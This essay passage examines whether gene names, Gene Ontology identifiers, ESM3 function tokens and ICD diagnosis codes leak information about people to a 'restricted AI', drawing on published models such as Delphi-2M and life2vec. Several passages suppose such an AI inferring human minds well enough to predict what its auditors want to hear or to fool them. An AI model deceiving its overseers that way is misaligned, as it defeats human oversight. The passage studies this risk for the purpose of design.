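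Names can also reveal things about people without working as language. A frog and a shrub have no biological reason to share the string "darwinii". A model that also had collection dates and places could detect that such strings cluster in particular years and regions across unrelated organisms, and infer that something travels around attaching them. The *caffra* vote leaves a similar trace in any database that keeps old and new names. Suppose each plant name has a 1% chance of changing in a given year for ordinary reasons, independently of the others. The chance that 200 particular names all change in the same year is 0.01²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A model could safely infer that the changes had a common cause outside the plants, but not what that cause was.

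For a restricted AI, then, isolated English words do little harm, as the sceptic says, but names still contain information about people. An engineer should treat the long descriptive names as prose and remove them, and give each gene or species one code that stays the same when its name changes. HGNC's numbers already work this way for human genes. The codes would hide the surnames, the jokes and the renaming of *caffra*, but they would also hide that KLF1 and KLF2 are related, which the model would have to infer from their sequences.

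## Gene Ontology terms: English names, numeric identifiers and hashed keywords

An engineer can replace gene names with codes with little loss, because the model still has each gene's sequence. A gene's function is harder to work out from its sequence, so biologists record it with terms from the Gene Ontology (GO), the catalogue that supplied GO:0042127 in the mouse-cell record. Each term has an English name and a number, and the catalogue also lists how the terms are related. An engineer can delete the English names and keep the numbers and relations, so GO is useful for measuring what the words contribute.

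### What a term contains

The Gene Ontology (GO) has 39,906 terms of three types, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025). The 10,155 *molecular functions* are things that a single protein or other gene product can do, such as binding to DNA to control a gene. The 4,052 *cellular components* are places or structures, such as the mitochondrion. The 25,699 *biological processes* are larger jobs that usually take several gene products, such as copying DNA.

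Funk, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Gene Ontology synonym generation rules lead to increased performance*, reproduce a typical entry:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | GO:0006900 |
| Name | membrane budding |
| Definition | "The evagination of a membrane resulting in formation of a vesicle." |
| Synonyms | membrane evagination, vesicle formation and two others |
| Is a type of | GO:0016044, membrane organization and biosynthesis |
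| Is part of | GO:0016192, vesicle-mediated transport |

The last two rows are links in a graph that connects all the terms. Other links record that one process regulates another, and in which direction. A term can have several parents, but following the links upwards never leads back to the same term.

Curators annotate a protein by attaching terms to it. A protein that takes part in membrane budding also takes part in every more general process above budding in the graph, so one code puts the protein into a series of nested groups.

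### How the names are built

Most GO names contain other GO names. Ogren, Cohen and colleagues (2004), in *The Compositional Structure of Gene Ontology Terms*, searched the June 2003 release, which had 16,451 names and synonyms. They found that 10,747 of these (65.3%) contained another complete term. The term behind GO:0042127, "regulation of cell proliferation", comes apart like this:

1. "Proliferation" means multiplying, and "cell" says what multiplies. Together they form "cell proliferation", which is a term in its own right (GO:0008283).
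2. Adding "regulation of" changes the meaning from the process to the control of the process. The same phrase turned an existing term into a new one 330 times in the 2003 release.
3. Adding "positive" or "negative" at the front would give the direction of control.

Someone who knew these rules and the term "cell migration" could interpret "negative regulation of cell migration" without having seen it before. By contrast, MeSH, a list of medical subject headings, puts "Mollicutes" under "Gram-Negative Bacteria", and a reader couldn't tell from the names that the two are connected.

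Funk and colleagues wrote 11 rules for splitting GO term names into parts, and at least one worked on 14,221 of the 25,471 terms. Their program then reworded the parts to produce phrases that biologists might use in papers. It correctly turned "vanillin catabolic process" into "breakdown of vanillin", but also turned "neuron development" into "neurotic development". The new phrases still made a program much better at finding GO terms in research articles, so the rules seem to be mostly right.

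GO names therefore do far better on the compositionality test than a list of tissues. They also express slightly more than chemical formulas, since a name can relate one process to another. But a name can't be used to deny anything or state an if–then rule, and its slots take only things like processes, substances and cell types, so it can't describe anyone's motives.

Ogren, Cohen and Hunter (2005), in *Implications of Compositionality in the Gene Ontology for Its Curation and Usage*, found that 74.5% of terms appeared in no more than seven manual annotations, and that the frequently used terms were shorter and less likely to contain another term. An engineer who tests a column of annotations would therefore find its terms less compositional than those in the full ontology.

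### A closed list that grows by rule

The list of terms is closed on any given day. With 39,906 terms, a single entry carries at most log₂ 39,906, or about 15.3 bits. A reviewer could read every name in about 111 hours, at ten seconds each. Some names would deserve closer review, because the catalogue has included terms such as "memory", "mating behavior" and "negative regulation of REM sleep".

The list changes over time, though, and Ogren, Cohen and Hunter showed that it grew largely by recombining existing terms. Curators added 3,652 terms between July 2003 and July 2004. Of these, 2,507 contained another complete term, and 2,696 differed from another term by exactly one word. In total, 3,294 terms (90.2%) met at least one criterion. Both criteria are based only on wording, so a few of the matches are probably coincidental.

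The rules allow many more terms than curators have written. In 2004, GO had 51 terms containing the word "proliferation". A separate catalogue listed 678 types of cell. Suppose each type can proliferate, differentiate or become active, and the name can begin with "regulation of", "positive regulation of", "negative regulation of" or none of these. That gives

678 × 3 × 4 = 8,136 possible terms

Many names that follow the grammar would be biological nonsense. Ogren, Cohen and Hunter took 50 existing names and replaced "proliferation" with "differentiation" or "activation", producing 100 candidates. GO already contained 55 of them, and two experts accepted 14 of the rest. The remaining 31 followed the grammar but described nothing worth naming, so the list of actual terms contains biological knowledge that the grammar doesn't.

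More recently the list has shrunk, with curators adding 768 terms and removing 4,173 over about three years to July 2025. Some of the removed terms were long combinations, such as "histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus". Curators now represent these with diagrams that link simpler terms, and had made 1,571 of them by July 2025. On a closure test, the list would appear to be stabilising, although people are still making new combinations in the diagrams.

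### What remains when only the numbers are left

If an engineer deletes the names, definitions and synonyms, the model's input still shows which proteins share a code. If the engineer keeps the graph, the input also includes much of the information that once appeared only in the names. In 2003, the only relations in GO were "is a type of" and "is part of". Only the names recorded that one process regulates another, so deleting them would have removed that information. GO now has separate links for regulation, which would remain.

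Many terms also have formal definitions. *DeepGOZero* (Kulmanov and Hoehndorf, 2022) gives the example of "regulation of binding", which GO defines as a biological regulation that regulates some binding. Replacing every name in that definition with a number does not change its structure.

DeepGOZero uses these definitions, but no names, to predict functions that none of the proteins in its training data have. It represents each term as a ball in a space with 1,024 dimensions. If one term is a type of another, training pushes its ball inside the other's. Each kind of relation is represented as a shift from one place to another in the space. A neural network places proteins in the same space according to the recognisable regions in their sequences.

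Kulmanov and Hoehndorf tested DeepGOZero on 16 terms after removing all annotations to them from the training data. They scored the results by AUC, the chance that the system ranks a protein with the function above one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. DeepGOZero averaged 0.745, compared with 0.898 when it was trained with those annotations. It scored 0.972 on proteins that inhibit a type of protein-cutting enzyme, but 0.400, worse than guessing, on structural parts of the ribosome. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Powers Protein Functional Annotation*, notes that the method is limited by the quality of the formal definitions it is given.

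The numeric identifiers also contain some information about the terms. "Regulation of cell migration" is GO:0030334 and "positive regulation of cell migration" is GO:0030335, presumably because somebody created them together. A model that read identifiers digit by digit could learn that terms with neighbouring numbers are often related, and perhaps roughly when curators became interested in a subject. An engineer can prevent this by renumbering the terms at random.

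Renumbering doesn't remove the human choices behind the graph. According to *The Gene Ontology Resource*, a small team of experts built it over 20 years, partly by reading the scientific literature. Aleksander and colleagues add that for many years it grew mainly when curators needed a term for a particular experiment, so it is probably most detailed where biologists have done the most work. A model could learn from that detail which parts of biology people care about, but this would hardly help it deceive an auditor.

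### What the names add

Akça, Uludoğan and colleagues (2026) compare names with relations most directly, in *STAR-GO*. They withheld the same 16 terms and trained versions of one system that received different information about each term. One version received only a summary of the term's English definition, produced by a language model trained on biomedical text, and another received only the term's position in the graph. The table shows each version's average AUC by type of term.

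| Type of term | Terms withheld | Text only | Graph only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular function | 5 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Biological process | 7 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Cellular component | 4 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The graph did as well as the text for processes and components, but was only slightly better than guessing for molecular functions. Akça and colleagues give an example that suggests why. A protein that breaks down ATP, the cell's energy carrier, has to bind it first, but in the graph "ATP binding" and "ATP hydrolysis activity" share only the most general ancestor, "molecular function". The terms' English descriptions make the connection much clearer. With only 16 terms, the averages are rough, but the gap for molecular functions is large.

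The words matter much less when the model has examples of every term. Akça and colleagues also trained a version that started without text or graph information about the terms and had to learn their meanings from annotated proteins. On a standard score that combines accuracy with completeness, it matched the full system for processes (both 0.548), nearly matched it for components (0.658 against 0.659) and did a little worse for molecular functions (0.691 against 0.719). It lost more on a measure that gives rare terms equal weight, and it still processed the terms in an order taken from the graph. Even so, a restricted AI could probably learn most common functions from codes alone.

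Char, Corley and colleagues (2025), in *ProtNote*, gave a model only the English description of each function. The model takes a protein sequence and a description, and estimates the probability that the description is true of the protein. They trained it on GO descriptions from July 2019, then tested it on terms that curators added between then and June 2024. The model can score a new function from its description without being retrained.

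For comparison, Char and colleagues matched each new term to the old term with the most similar wording and reused an existing system's predictions for the old one. This method scored 0.16 and ProtNote scored 0.21, on a scale where 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. On enzyme descriptions from a different catalogue, the method scored 0.21 and ProtNote scored 0.31. For terms that both systems had trained on, however, ProtNote scored 0.60, slightly below the 0.64 of the existing system, which treats each term as an arbitrary label. Reading the names helps with functions the model has never seen, but otherwise seems to add little.

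ProtNote processes text with E5, a general-purpose language model that was already trained on English and that Char and colleagues left unchanged during training. When E5 converts "regulation of cell proliferation" into numbers, the result reflects a huge amount of earlier training text, and ProtNote only has to learn how those numbers relate to proteins. The text-only version of STAR-GO benefited from the same kind of earlier training. These results therefore show what names add for a model that can already process English, which a restricted AI could not do.

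Building E5 into a restricted AI would bring in whatever information about people E5 encodes. A language model trained only on biology papers might encode less, but probably still some, because people write those papers. Char and colleagues also got worse results from BioGPT, a biomedical language model, possibly because it isn't designed to summarise whole sentences.

Without a ready-made reader, a restricted AI could still learn a little English from the names, as it could from the long gene names. It might learn what "regulation of" does from pairs such as "cell proliferation" and "regulation of cell proliferation". But it could learn the same thing from the graph's regulation links without any English, so the names are mostly redundant where the graph is good. They would be most useful for molecular functions, where the graph is weak and formal definitions are rare. Among the rarely annotated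 terms that Kulmanov and Hoehndorf examined, 4,598 of 11,092 processes had a formal definition, but only 95 of 4,791 molecular functions did.

### Whether relations give the names away

An engineer who keeps the graph should also ask whether a model could use it to recover the deleted words. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, studied a similar problem in children, who learn many words without anyone pointing at the object and naming it. Foxes and rabbits, for example, tend to appear together in both pictures and sentences. Roads and Love propose that if each concept has a distinctive pattern of similarities to the others, one could match words to pictures by comparing the patterns.

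Suppose a model knows how similar three codes are to each other, and separately how similar three words are:

| Pair of codes | Similarity | Pair of words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 and 23 | 0.9 | membrane and vesicle | 0.8 |
| 23 and 41 | 0.4 | membrane and memory | 0.3 |
| 17 and 41 | 0.2 | vesicle and memory | 0.1 |

Code 23 is in the two most similar pairs of codes, and "membrane" is in the two most similar pairs of words, so 23 probably means "membrane". That makes 17 "vesicle" and 41 "memory". Roads and Love score a matching by the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities, which is 1 here because the pairs are in the same order in both sets. Swapping the meanings of 17 and 23 lowers the score to 0.5, and swapping the meanings of 23 and 41 instead lowers it to −1.

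They applied this score to real data, taking word similarities from 840 billion tokens of web text and picture similarities from which objects appear together in about 9 million labelled images. They generated thousands of matchings, from nearly perfect to mostly wrong, and checked whether the more accurate ones scored higher. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. More concepts make the problem easier because each has more neighbours to distinguish it. Adding sounds as a third source also helped, mostly when there were few concepts.

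With 39,906 terms, GO would seem an easy target, but there are good reasons to expect less from it:

- **The model needs a second system to match against.** The graph contains no English. Stray sentences that got past a filter would be far too few to show how thousands of English words relate to each other.
- **Finding the best matching is hard.** Roads and Love knew the right answer and generated matchings around it. They left the search itself as an open problem. There are about 3 × 10⁶¹⁴ ways to match 300 concepts with 300 words.
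- **Close neighbours are easy to confuse.** Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by only 0.16% on average, against 1.31% for concepts from different groups. GO is full of close neighbours, such as terms for increasing the production of one immune signal or another.
- **Some terms occupy mirrored positions.** "Positive regulation" and "negative regulation" of the same process both come under "regulation" of that process. If the types of link are also coded, little in the graph indicates which is which.

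People also labelled many of the images that Roads and Love used, so both systems partly reflected human categories. When Roads and Love used image features that a network had learned without labels, the match with text was still fairly good. GO's graph is entirely human-made, which may make it easier to match with English.

A restricted AI would therefore be unlikely to learn any English from the graph alone. If it later gained access to a large body of English, it could use the graph to work out which part of biology a word belongs to, and each word it identified would make the next one easier to identify. But it could then learn about people directly from the English text, so the graph would be a minor concern.

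### From keywords to integers in ESM3

Some protein models use neither names nor arbitrary codes. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* handles the sequence, structure and function of proteins together, and it has designed a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% similar to the closest known one. Its information about function starts as English and reaches the model as integers. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, describe the conversion, which works on each amino acid in a protein separately:

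1. A program looks up the amino acid's position in InterPro, a database of protein families and their recognisable regions. It collects the names of the matching entries, the GO terms linked to them, and all the more general GO terms above those.
2. It counts the keywords in this text, using a fixed vocabulary of 68,103 single words and two-word phrases.
3. It gives each keyword a weight, so that rare words count for more than common ones. If several entries cover the same amino acid, it keeps the highest weight for each keyword.
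4. It converts the list of weights into eight integers, each between 0 and 255.

The weighting in step 3 is called *TF-IDF*, for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". A common version is

weight = count × log₂(N / n)

where the count is how often the keyword occurs in this description, N is the number of descriptions, and n is the number that contain the keyword. If "of" is in every description, its weight is log₂ 1 = 0, so it drops out. A word that occurs once here and in half of all descriptions has a weight of 1, and one that occurs once here and in an eighth of them has a weight of 3.

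Step 4 uses *locality-sensitive hashing*, a way of shortening data so that similar inputs tend to get the same output. The program uses a fixed set of rules, usually chosen at random, each of which assigns a number to every keyword. For each rule, the program multiplies each keyword's number by its weight and adds up the results. It records 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative. Eight rules give eight binary digits, which form one integer from 0 to 255. ESM3 uses eight sets of eight rules.

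A toy version with three rules shows why phrases that share words tend to get similar tokens. Suppose "proliferation", "ion" and "transport" have a weight of 3, and "regulation", "cell", "positive" and "negative" have a weight of 1. The rules are:

| Rule | regulation | cell | proliferation | positive | negative | ion | transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
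| B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

For "positive regulation of cell proliferation", rule A gives 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so the first digit is 1. The other totals work the same way:

| Phrase | A | B | C | Digits | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive regulation of cell proliferation | 2 | −2 | 1 | 101 | 5 |
| negative regulation of cell proliferation | 4 | −4 | −1 | 100 | 4 |
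| ion transport | −6 | −6 | 9 | 001 | 1 |

The first two phrases share most of their weight, so most rules give them the same digit. (Tokens 5 and 4 are adjacent only because the digit that differs comes last. ESM3 treats the integers as separate symbols, so what matters is whether two tokens are identical.)

For random rules, the chance that two descriptions get the same digit is 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between their lists of weights. The angle between the two proliferation phrases is about 24°, so each digit matches with probability 0.87. All eight digits of a token match with probability 0.87⁸, or about 0.33, so about 2.6 of the eight tokens should be identical. "Ion transport" shares no keywords with either phrase, so the angle is 90° and each token matches 0.4% of the time.

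The two phrases have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings, since one refers to speeding up cell division and the other to slowing it down. The hash captures only the similarity in wording, so the model has to learn the difference in meaning from proteins.

### Whether the integers are language

ESM3's main network processes these descriptions as function tokens, not as text. During training, Hayes and colleagues usually hid all the function tokens and had the network predict them from other information about the protein, such as its sequence or structure. A second, much smaller network turns the predicted tokens back into keywords, so the two networks together can take a protein and produce English words that a biologist might use to describe it.

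The tokens form a closed vocabulary, since each has only 256 ordinary values plus a few special ones. But a reviewer can't read the list of values and remove anything about people, as they could with tissues, because no value corresponds to a particular word. Eight tokens together have 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible combinations of ordinary values, so the reviewer would have to check the 68,103 keywords instead.

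They are compositional only in a loose sense. Anyone with the keyword weights and the rules can calculate the tokens for a new phrase, but recovering the words from the tokens requires a trained network, because many sets of keywords could give the same eight integers. The conversion also loses most of the grammar, so a list of keywords can show the topic of a description without showing its full meaning. For example, "protein transport regulates cell growth" and "cell growth regulates protein transport" contain the same words and differ only in two of their four two-word phrases.

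The word-list test finds nothing in the ESM3 tokens because they contain no English words. This is a serious miss, since the tokens were calculated entirely from English. They also keep more of the English than GO's identifiers do. The tokens reveal that "positive regulation of cell proliferation" and "negative regulation of cell proliferation" share words, but randomly renumbered identifiers do not.

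The tokens can't reveal more about people than the descriptions they came from. If T stands for the tokens and the program calculates them from the label L by a known rule, then

I(H; T | X) ≤ I(H; L | X)

The descriptions concern proteins, so there is little to reveal, but hashing would not make a more revealing field safe. If the technicians' notes were hashed the same way, the tokens would still show which notes used similar words. A model could learn that certain tokens tend to appear before a review without seeing the original words.

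The integers do poorly on the first three tests of language because they have a closed set of symbols, almost no grammar and no recognisable words. They are better described as a compressed index of English keywords. This index is useful to EvolutionaryScale because scientists can prompt ESM3 with combinations of keywords, but a restricted AI doesn't need it.

ESM3 also has a simpler way to handle labels that mark the working parts of a protein. It uses a list of 1,478 entries and learns what each one means from scratch. Tang (2025), in *Integrating Functional Knowledge into Protein Design*, argues that ESM3 doesn't capture function well enough, and instead attaches GO labels directly to individual amino acids. An engineer building a restricted AI could attach randomly numbered GO terms in the same way and keep the graph's links, which preserve many of the relationships between terms without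 recording their wording.

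## Diagnosis codes: no English words, much about people

A Gene Ontology number refers to something proteins do. A filter would treat the code F32.1 in much the same way, but this code means a doctor judged somebody to be moderately depressed. It comes from the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes so that countries can count illnesses and deaths consistently. Several research groups have trained AI models on long sequences of such codes, without any of the doctors' prose.

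### From a conversation to a code

The tenth edition, ICD-10, has 21 chapters and more than 14,000 codes. A letter and two digits give the category, and anything after the point adds detail. F32.1 might enter a record like this:

1. A patient tells a doctor about five weeks of low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, poor appetite and trouble concentrating.
2. The doctor compares this with WHO's guidelines, which normally require the symptoms to have lasted two weeks. Low mood and loss of interest are core symptoms, and two core symptoms with three others make the episode moderate.
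3. The doctor writes "moderate depressive episode", and a clerk looks up the code.

The record includes the doctor's diagnosis but almost nothing the patient said. Like a chemist's colour word, the code depends on an observer's judgement, but here the observer is judging another person's mind.

A filter would probably accept the column as data. The code list is closed between official updates, and one entry carries at most log₂ 14,000, or about 13.8 bits. The column contains no words from an English word list. The codes are only partly compositional. Someone who knows that F10.2 is alcohol dependence and that F11 covers opioids can work out that F11.2 is opioid dependence, but the same ".2" in F32.2 means that a depressive episode is severe.

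The chapter on external causes records how an injury happened, and often what somebody intended. Suppose four patients arrive at a hospital with the same amount of paracetamol in their blood. All four get T39.1, the code for that kind of poisoning, and each gets one more:

| Second code | What it means |
|---|---|
| X40 | The patient took the drug by accident |
| X60 | The patient meant to harm themselves |
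| X85 | Somebody else poisoned the patient |
| Y10 | Nobody could establish the intent |

The blood test can't distinguish accidental poisoning (X40) from intentional self-poisoning (X60). If it leaves the two equally likely, the doctor's choice of code adds one bit of information about what the patient intended, assuming the choice is correct. If the doctor was partly guessing, some of that information is about the doctor's judgment instead of the patient's intent.

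Another chapter covers circumstances that bring people to health services but are not illnesses. Z59.0 means that the patient is homeless, Z56.0 that they are unemployed, and Z63.5 that a separation or divorce has disrupted the family. These codes contain almost no direct information about the patient's body.

### How homosexuality left the list

In 1948 WHO published ICD-6, the first edition to classify mental disorders, which listed homosexuality as a sexual deviation. WHO dropped that diagnosis from ICD-10, which it approved in 1990. In *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation*, Cochran, Drescher and colleagues (2014) attribute such changes to new human rights standards and to a lack of evidence that homosexuality was a disorder.

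American psychiatrists had already voted in December 1973 to remove homosexuality from their own manual, the DSM. According to *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, a review of this history, the main reason was campaigning by lesbian and gay activists. But the committee in charge also had to define mental disorder. It decided that disorders regularly cause distress or impair social functioning, and that homosexuality by itself does neither.

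Until 1987, the DSM kept a diagnosis for people who were unhappy about being gay. *Out of DSM* attributes this to political compromise and mentions critics who asked whether short people unhappy about their height were ill too. ICD-10 nevertheless included a similar category, F66.1, for someone who wishes their sexual orientation were different and may seek treatment to change it.

Cochran and colleagues reviewed these categories for WHO and found almost no research on them. The last peer-reviewed reference to the unhappiness diagnosis was from 1995, and two neighbouring categories had no publications. They pointed out that ICD-10 excludes social deviance without personal dysfunction from mental disorders, so distress caused by other people's hostility shouldn't have counted as one. They recommended deleting the whole group, and ICD-11, which took effect in 2022, leaves it out.

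In ICD-9, the previous edition, homosexuality had the code 302.0. A model trained on records from before and after the change could learn that 302.0 had no direct successor, while the code for diabetes, 250, continued as E10 to E14. As with the renaming of *caffra* plants, the code was dropped because people's judgement had changed, not the thing they were describing. A model couldn't recover the argument behind the change from one missing code, but it might learn that the list depends on more than facts about the body.

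### Whose purposes the categories serve

The sociologists Bowker and Star (1999) argue in *Sorting Things Out* that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another." They think this is inescapable and not always bad, but they want people to notice it. One of their examples is an American immigration policy that classified some races and classes as desirable residents, which led to quotas favouring affluent northern and western Europeans.

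Medical categories also serve people other than doctors and patients. A health department needs X40 and X60 kept apart because it would prevent accidental overdoses and suicides in different ways. Bowker and Star cite the anthropologist Allan Young's observation that psychiatrists use the DSM's terms with each other and with their accounting departments, often without believing in the categories. *The Kindness of Strangers* (Bowker, 1998) finds that the ICD still carries many traces of its administrative past. It is presented as a statistical classification, and a disease too rare to be worth counting may have to share a code with others.

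I think this shows convincingly that diagnosis codes contain information about the people who wrote the list, but it doesn't show how much of that information a model would learn from the codes alone. Bowker and Star could also read the category names, manuals and archives, which an engineer would withhold from a restricted AI.

### How Delphi-2M works

Delphi-2M gives a better idea of what a model can learn from diagnosis codes. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, built it by adapting GPT-2 to take a list of a patient's diagnoses, with the age at each one, instead of text. Its vocabulary has 1,270 tokens: 1,256 diagnoses, death, two tokens for sex, nine for levels of smoking, drinking and body mass, and two filler tokens. The model uses only the first three characters of each code, so F32.1 becomes F32.

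An ordinary language model predicts which token comes next. Delphi-2M also predicts when, by giving each possible event i a rate λᵢ. The chance that event j comes first is

P(j is next) = λⱼ / Σ λᵢ

and, if the rate stays constant, the chance that j happens within a time t is 1 − e^(−λⱼt).

Suppose the only possible events are depression, at a rate of 0.02 per year, and diabetes and death, at 0.01 each. The rates total 0.04, so depression comes first half the time, the average wait for any event is 25 years, and the chance of depression within a year is about 2%. Rates wouldn't stay constant for 25 years, so Shmatko and colleagues insert a "no event" token about every five years, which lets the model update its rates. To simulate a life, the program draws a random waiting time for each possible event, adds the event with the shortest wait to the history, and repeats.

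Delphi-2M was trained on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and another 100,639 were held back for testing. On those held back, its average AUC was about 0.76, where guessing scores 0.5. It fell to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. The model did about as well as the risk scores that doctors use for heart disease and dementia, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test.

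The researchers then ran the model on 1.93 million Danes without retraining it. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on British data. The small drop suggests that most of what the model learned wasn't specific to British records, especially since the Danish data had no information on smoking, drinking or weight.

Individual lives remain hard to predict. When Delphi-2M simulated people's futures from the age of 60, about 17% of the diagnoses it predicted for the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions based on age and sex alone.

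### What it learned besides disease

Some of Delphi-2M's predictions reflect how its data was collected. Its predicted rates for diseases found only in hospital records averaged ten times higher for people who already had another hospital record. Part of this difference is real, since people who go to hospital tend to be sicker. But some participants' hospital records were unavailable, and the model had learned to infer whose were missing. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of AI systems that simulate patients, warns more generally that the future in such records "is not purely biological".

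UK Biobank's volunteers are also whiter, richer and better educated than the British population. Researchers recruited most of them between the ages of 40 and 70, so nobody in the study died young, and it has little data on people over 80. These gaps distort the model's estimates of mortality and of the diseases that cause it.

The bias most relevant to a restricted AI concerns poverty. People in deprived areas get more diagnoses, and Delphi-2M predicts more for them, although its training data included no measure of deprivation. Shmatko and colleagues had also left out the chapters of codes on external causes and social circumstances. The model presumably picked up the pattern from people's earlier illnesses and from their smoking, drinking and weight. A model may therefore learn about people's circumstances even if an engineer removes every code that describes them.

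### Larger models trained on coded events

Epic, an American company that makes software for hospital records, has since trained much larger models. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, which processes visits, test results, prescriptions and procedures as well as diagnoses, but no clinical notes. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which also covers children and processes blood pressure, weight and recorded deaths.

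| Model | Source of records | Vocabulary | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M | 402,799 British volunteers | 1,270 | 2.2 million |
| Comet | 118 million patients | 7,105 | Up to 1 billion |
| Curiosity-0826-4B | A database of over 300 million patients | 14,704 | 4.3 billion |

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks, and it generally matched or beat models trained for each task separately. It could estimate how many times a patient would visit an emergency department in the next year and predict which patients with alcohol problems would go into withdrawal. Curiosity-0826-4B predicts deaths with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.94, depending on the setting and the time window. It also predicts new cases of dementia and alcohol use disorder.

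Other countries are building similar systems. Vedomosti's *Российская модель ИИ предупредила о болезнях более чем 170 000 пациентов* (2026) reports that a model from the Russian institute AIRI has made forecasts for more than 170,000 patients in the Lipetsk region, and that it was more accurate than a British counterpart on about 82% of diagnoses.

An older model, life2vec, used codes for much more than health. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, trained it on Danish records of diagnoses, jobs, incomes and addresses. It received income as 100 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate their order. After training, its internal representations put all 100 in the right order. A model can therefore learn what opaque identifiers mean from records of people's lives.

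### Bodies, behaviour and concepts

A diagnosis code can reveal facts about a body, about what somebody did or how they live, or about the concepts of the people who wrote the list of codes. Many codes reveal all three, in very different proportions.

| Code | Body | Behaviour and circumstances | Concepts behind the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| E11, type 2 diabetes | Blood sugar stays too high | Hints about diet and exercise | Where doctors set the cutoff |
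| F10.2, alcohol dependence | Tolerance and withdrawal | The person finds it hard to stop drinking | Dependence is an illness, not a vice |
| X60, self-poisoning with a painkiller | A drug has entered the body | The person meant to harm themselves | Intent is worth recording |
| Z59.0, homelessness | Nothing directly | The person has no home | Housing affects health |
| F66.1, unwanted sexual orientation | Nothing directly | The person wishes to be different | That wish can be a disorder |

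A medical AI is mostly meant to work with information about bodies. From this information, a restricted AI would learn that people are fragile and what makes them ill. That knowledge could matter if the system were hostile, but it wouldn't help the system predict what an auditor wants to hear.

The concepts behind the list are closer to human values, since they include what doctors count as harm, distress or normal behaviour. But as with UCUM's metric column, another million records add nothing to the list, although they show more about how doctors apply it.

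Behaviour seems to me the most important of the three for someone who wants an AI that can't model minds, because patient records describe a vast number of things people did, and every new record can add more.

This behaviour includes the doctors' own. Nagarathnam and colleagues gave Curiosity-0826-4B a patient's history and the heading of a new visit, and had it predict what would happen during the visit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.52 for predicting which numerical laboratory tests staff would carry out at an office visit, up from 0.42 for its predecessor. It scored 0.92 for tests during hospital admissions. Much of this testing is routine, since hospitals run the same tests on nearly everyone with chest pain. Still, the model is learning how trained professionals respond to evidence, and an AI would need the same kind of information about its auditors.

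### Predicting disease and predicting beliefs

A defender of training on codes could reply that predicting disease is very different from predicting beliefs. A model can learn that heart attacks often follow diabetes without representing anyone's thoughts. Knowing that 2% of people like this patient will become depressed next year is also different from knowing what to say to one of them. Observador's *Inteligência Artificial prevê aparecimento de mais de 1.000 doenças* (2025) reports that Delphi-2M is less reliable for mental-health disorders, because they depend on unpredictable life events.

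I find this persuasive for most of the ICD, but much less so for the mental-health chapter, where many codes stand for mental states. F40 means an irrational fear, and F22 means a delusion. A model that predicts F22 predicts that a person will come to believe something their doctor considers false, though the code doesn't identify the belief. In Delphi-2M, a diagnosis from this chapter raised the predicted rates of others in the same chapter, and the effect was still visible ten years later.

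Delphi-2M's weakness on mental health may also come partly from its data. A model can't predict job loss or divorce if it never sees such events, but the ICD has codes for both. A model that repeatedly saw Z56.0 (unemployment) followed by F32 (depressive episode), and F32 by X60 (intentional self-poisoning), could learn roughly that losing work can make people miserable and that misery can lead them to harm themselves, even without the words "work" or "misery".

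The best evidence that codes can reveal what people think of themselves comes from life2vec. Savcisens and colleagues trained the model to predict how 9,794 Danes had answered four items on a personality questionnaire, including "On most days, I feel cheerful and optimistic." It did better than random guessing, and better than an older type of network on all four items, although only two of those differences were statistically significant.

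This result is limited evidence about diagnosis codes. The inputs included jobs and incomes, which may have supplied most of the information, and the model needed thousands of completed questionnaires to learn what to look for. A restricted AI would have no questionnaires, but it might not need them if its operators later gave it feedback. It could try to match each approval or rejection, like a questionnaire answer, with patterns it had already learned.

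### Removing the codes about minds

An engineer could delete the chapters on mental disorders, external causes and social circumstances. This would remove the most revealing labels, but the chapters don't cleanly separate mental from physical conditions. *Beyond Missing Data* (2025), a study of early signs of dementia, combines codes from F00 and G30 to find patients with Alzheimer's disease, because the ICD lists it both as a mental disorder and as a disease of the nervous system. Deleting the F codes would lose some of these patients and keep others.

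Other fields would still reveal some of the information in the deleted codes. Comet's prescriptions use an international drug classification in which N06A means an antidepressant, so a model could often infer that a patient was depressed. If the engineer deletes X60 but keeps T39.1, a series of paracetamol poisonings in one adult would still suggest self-harm. Comet also has 1,231 tokens for the main complaint at each visit, which is usually a short version of what the patient said was wrong.

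Combining data from different hospitals adds another problem, because hospitals code the same illness differently. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) attributes this to differences in coding standards, medical practice and billing. It addresses the problem partly by matching codes' text descriptions. An engineer who did the same would be using English to decide which codes the model treats as equivalent, even though the model received no English.

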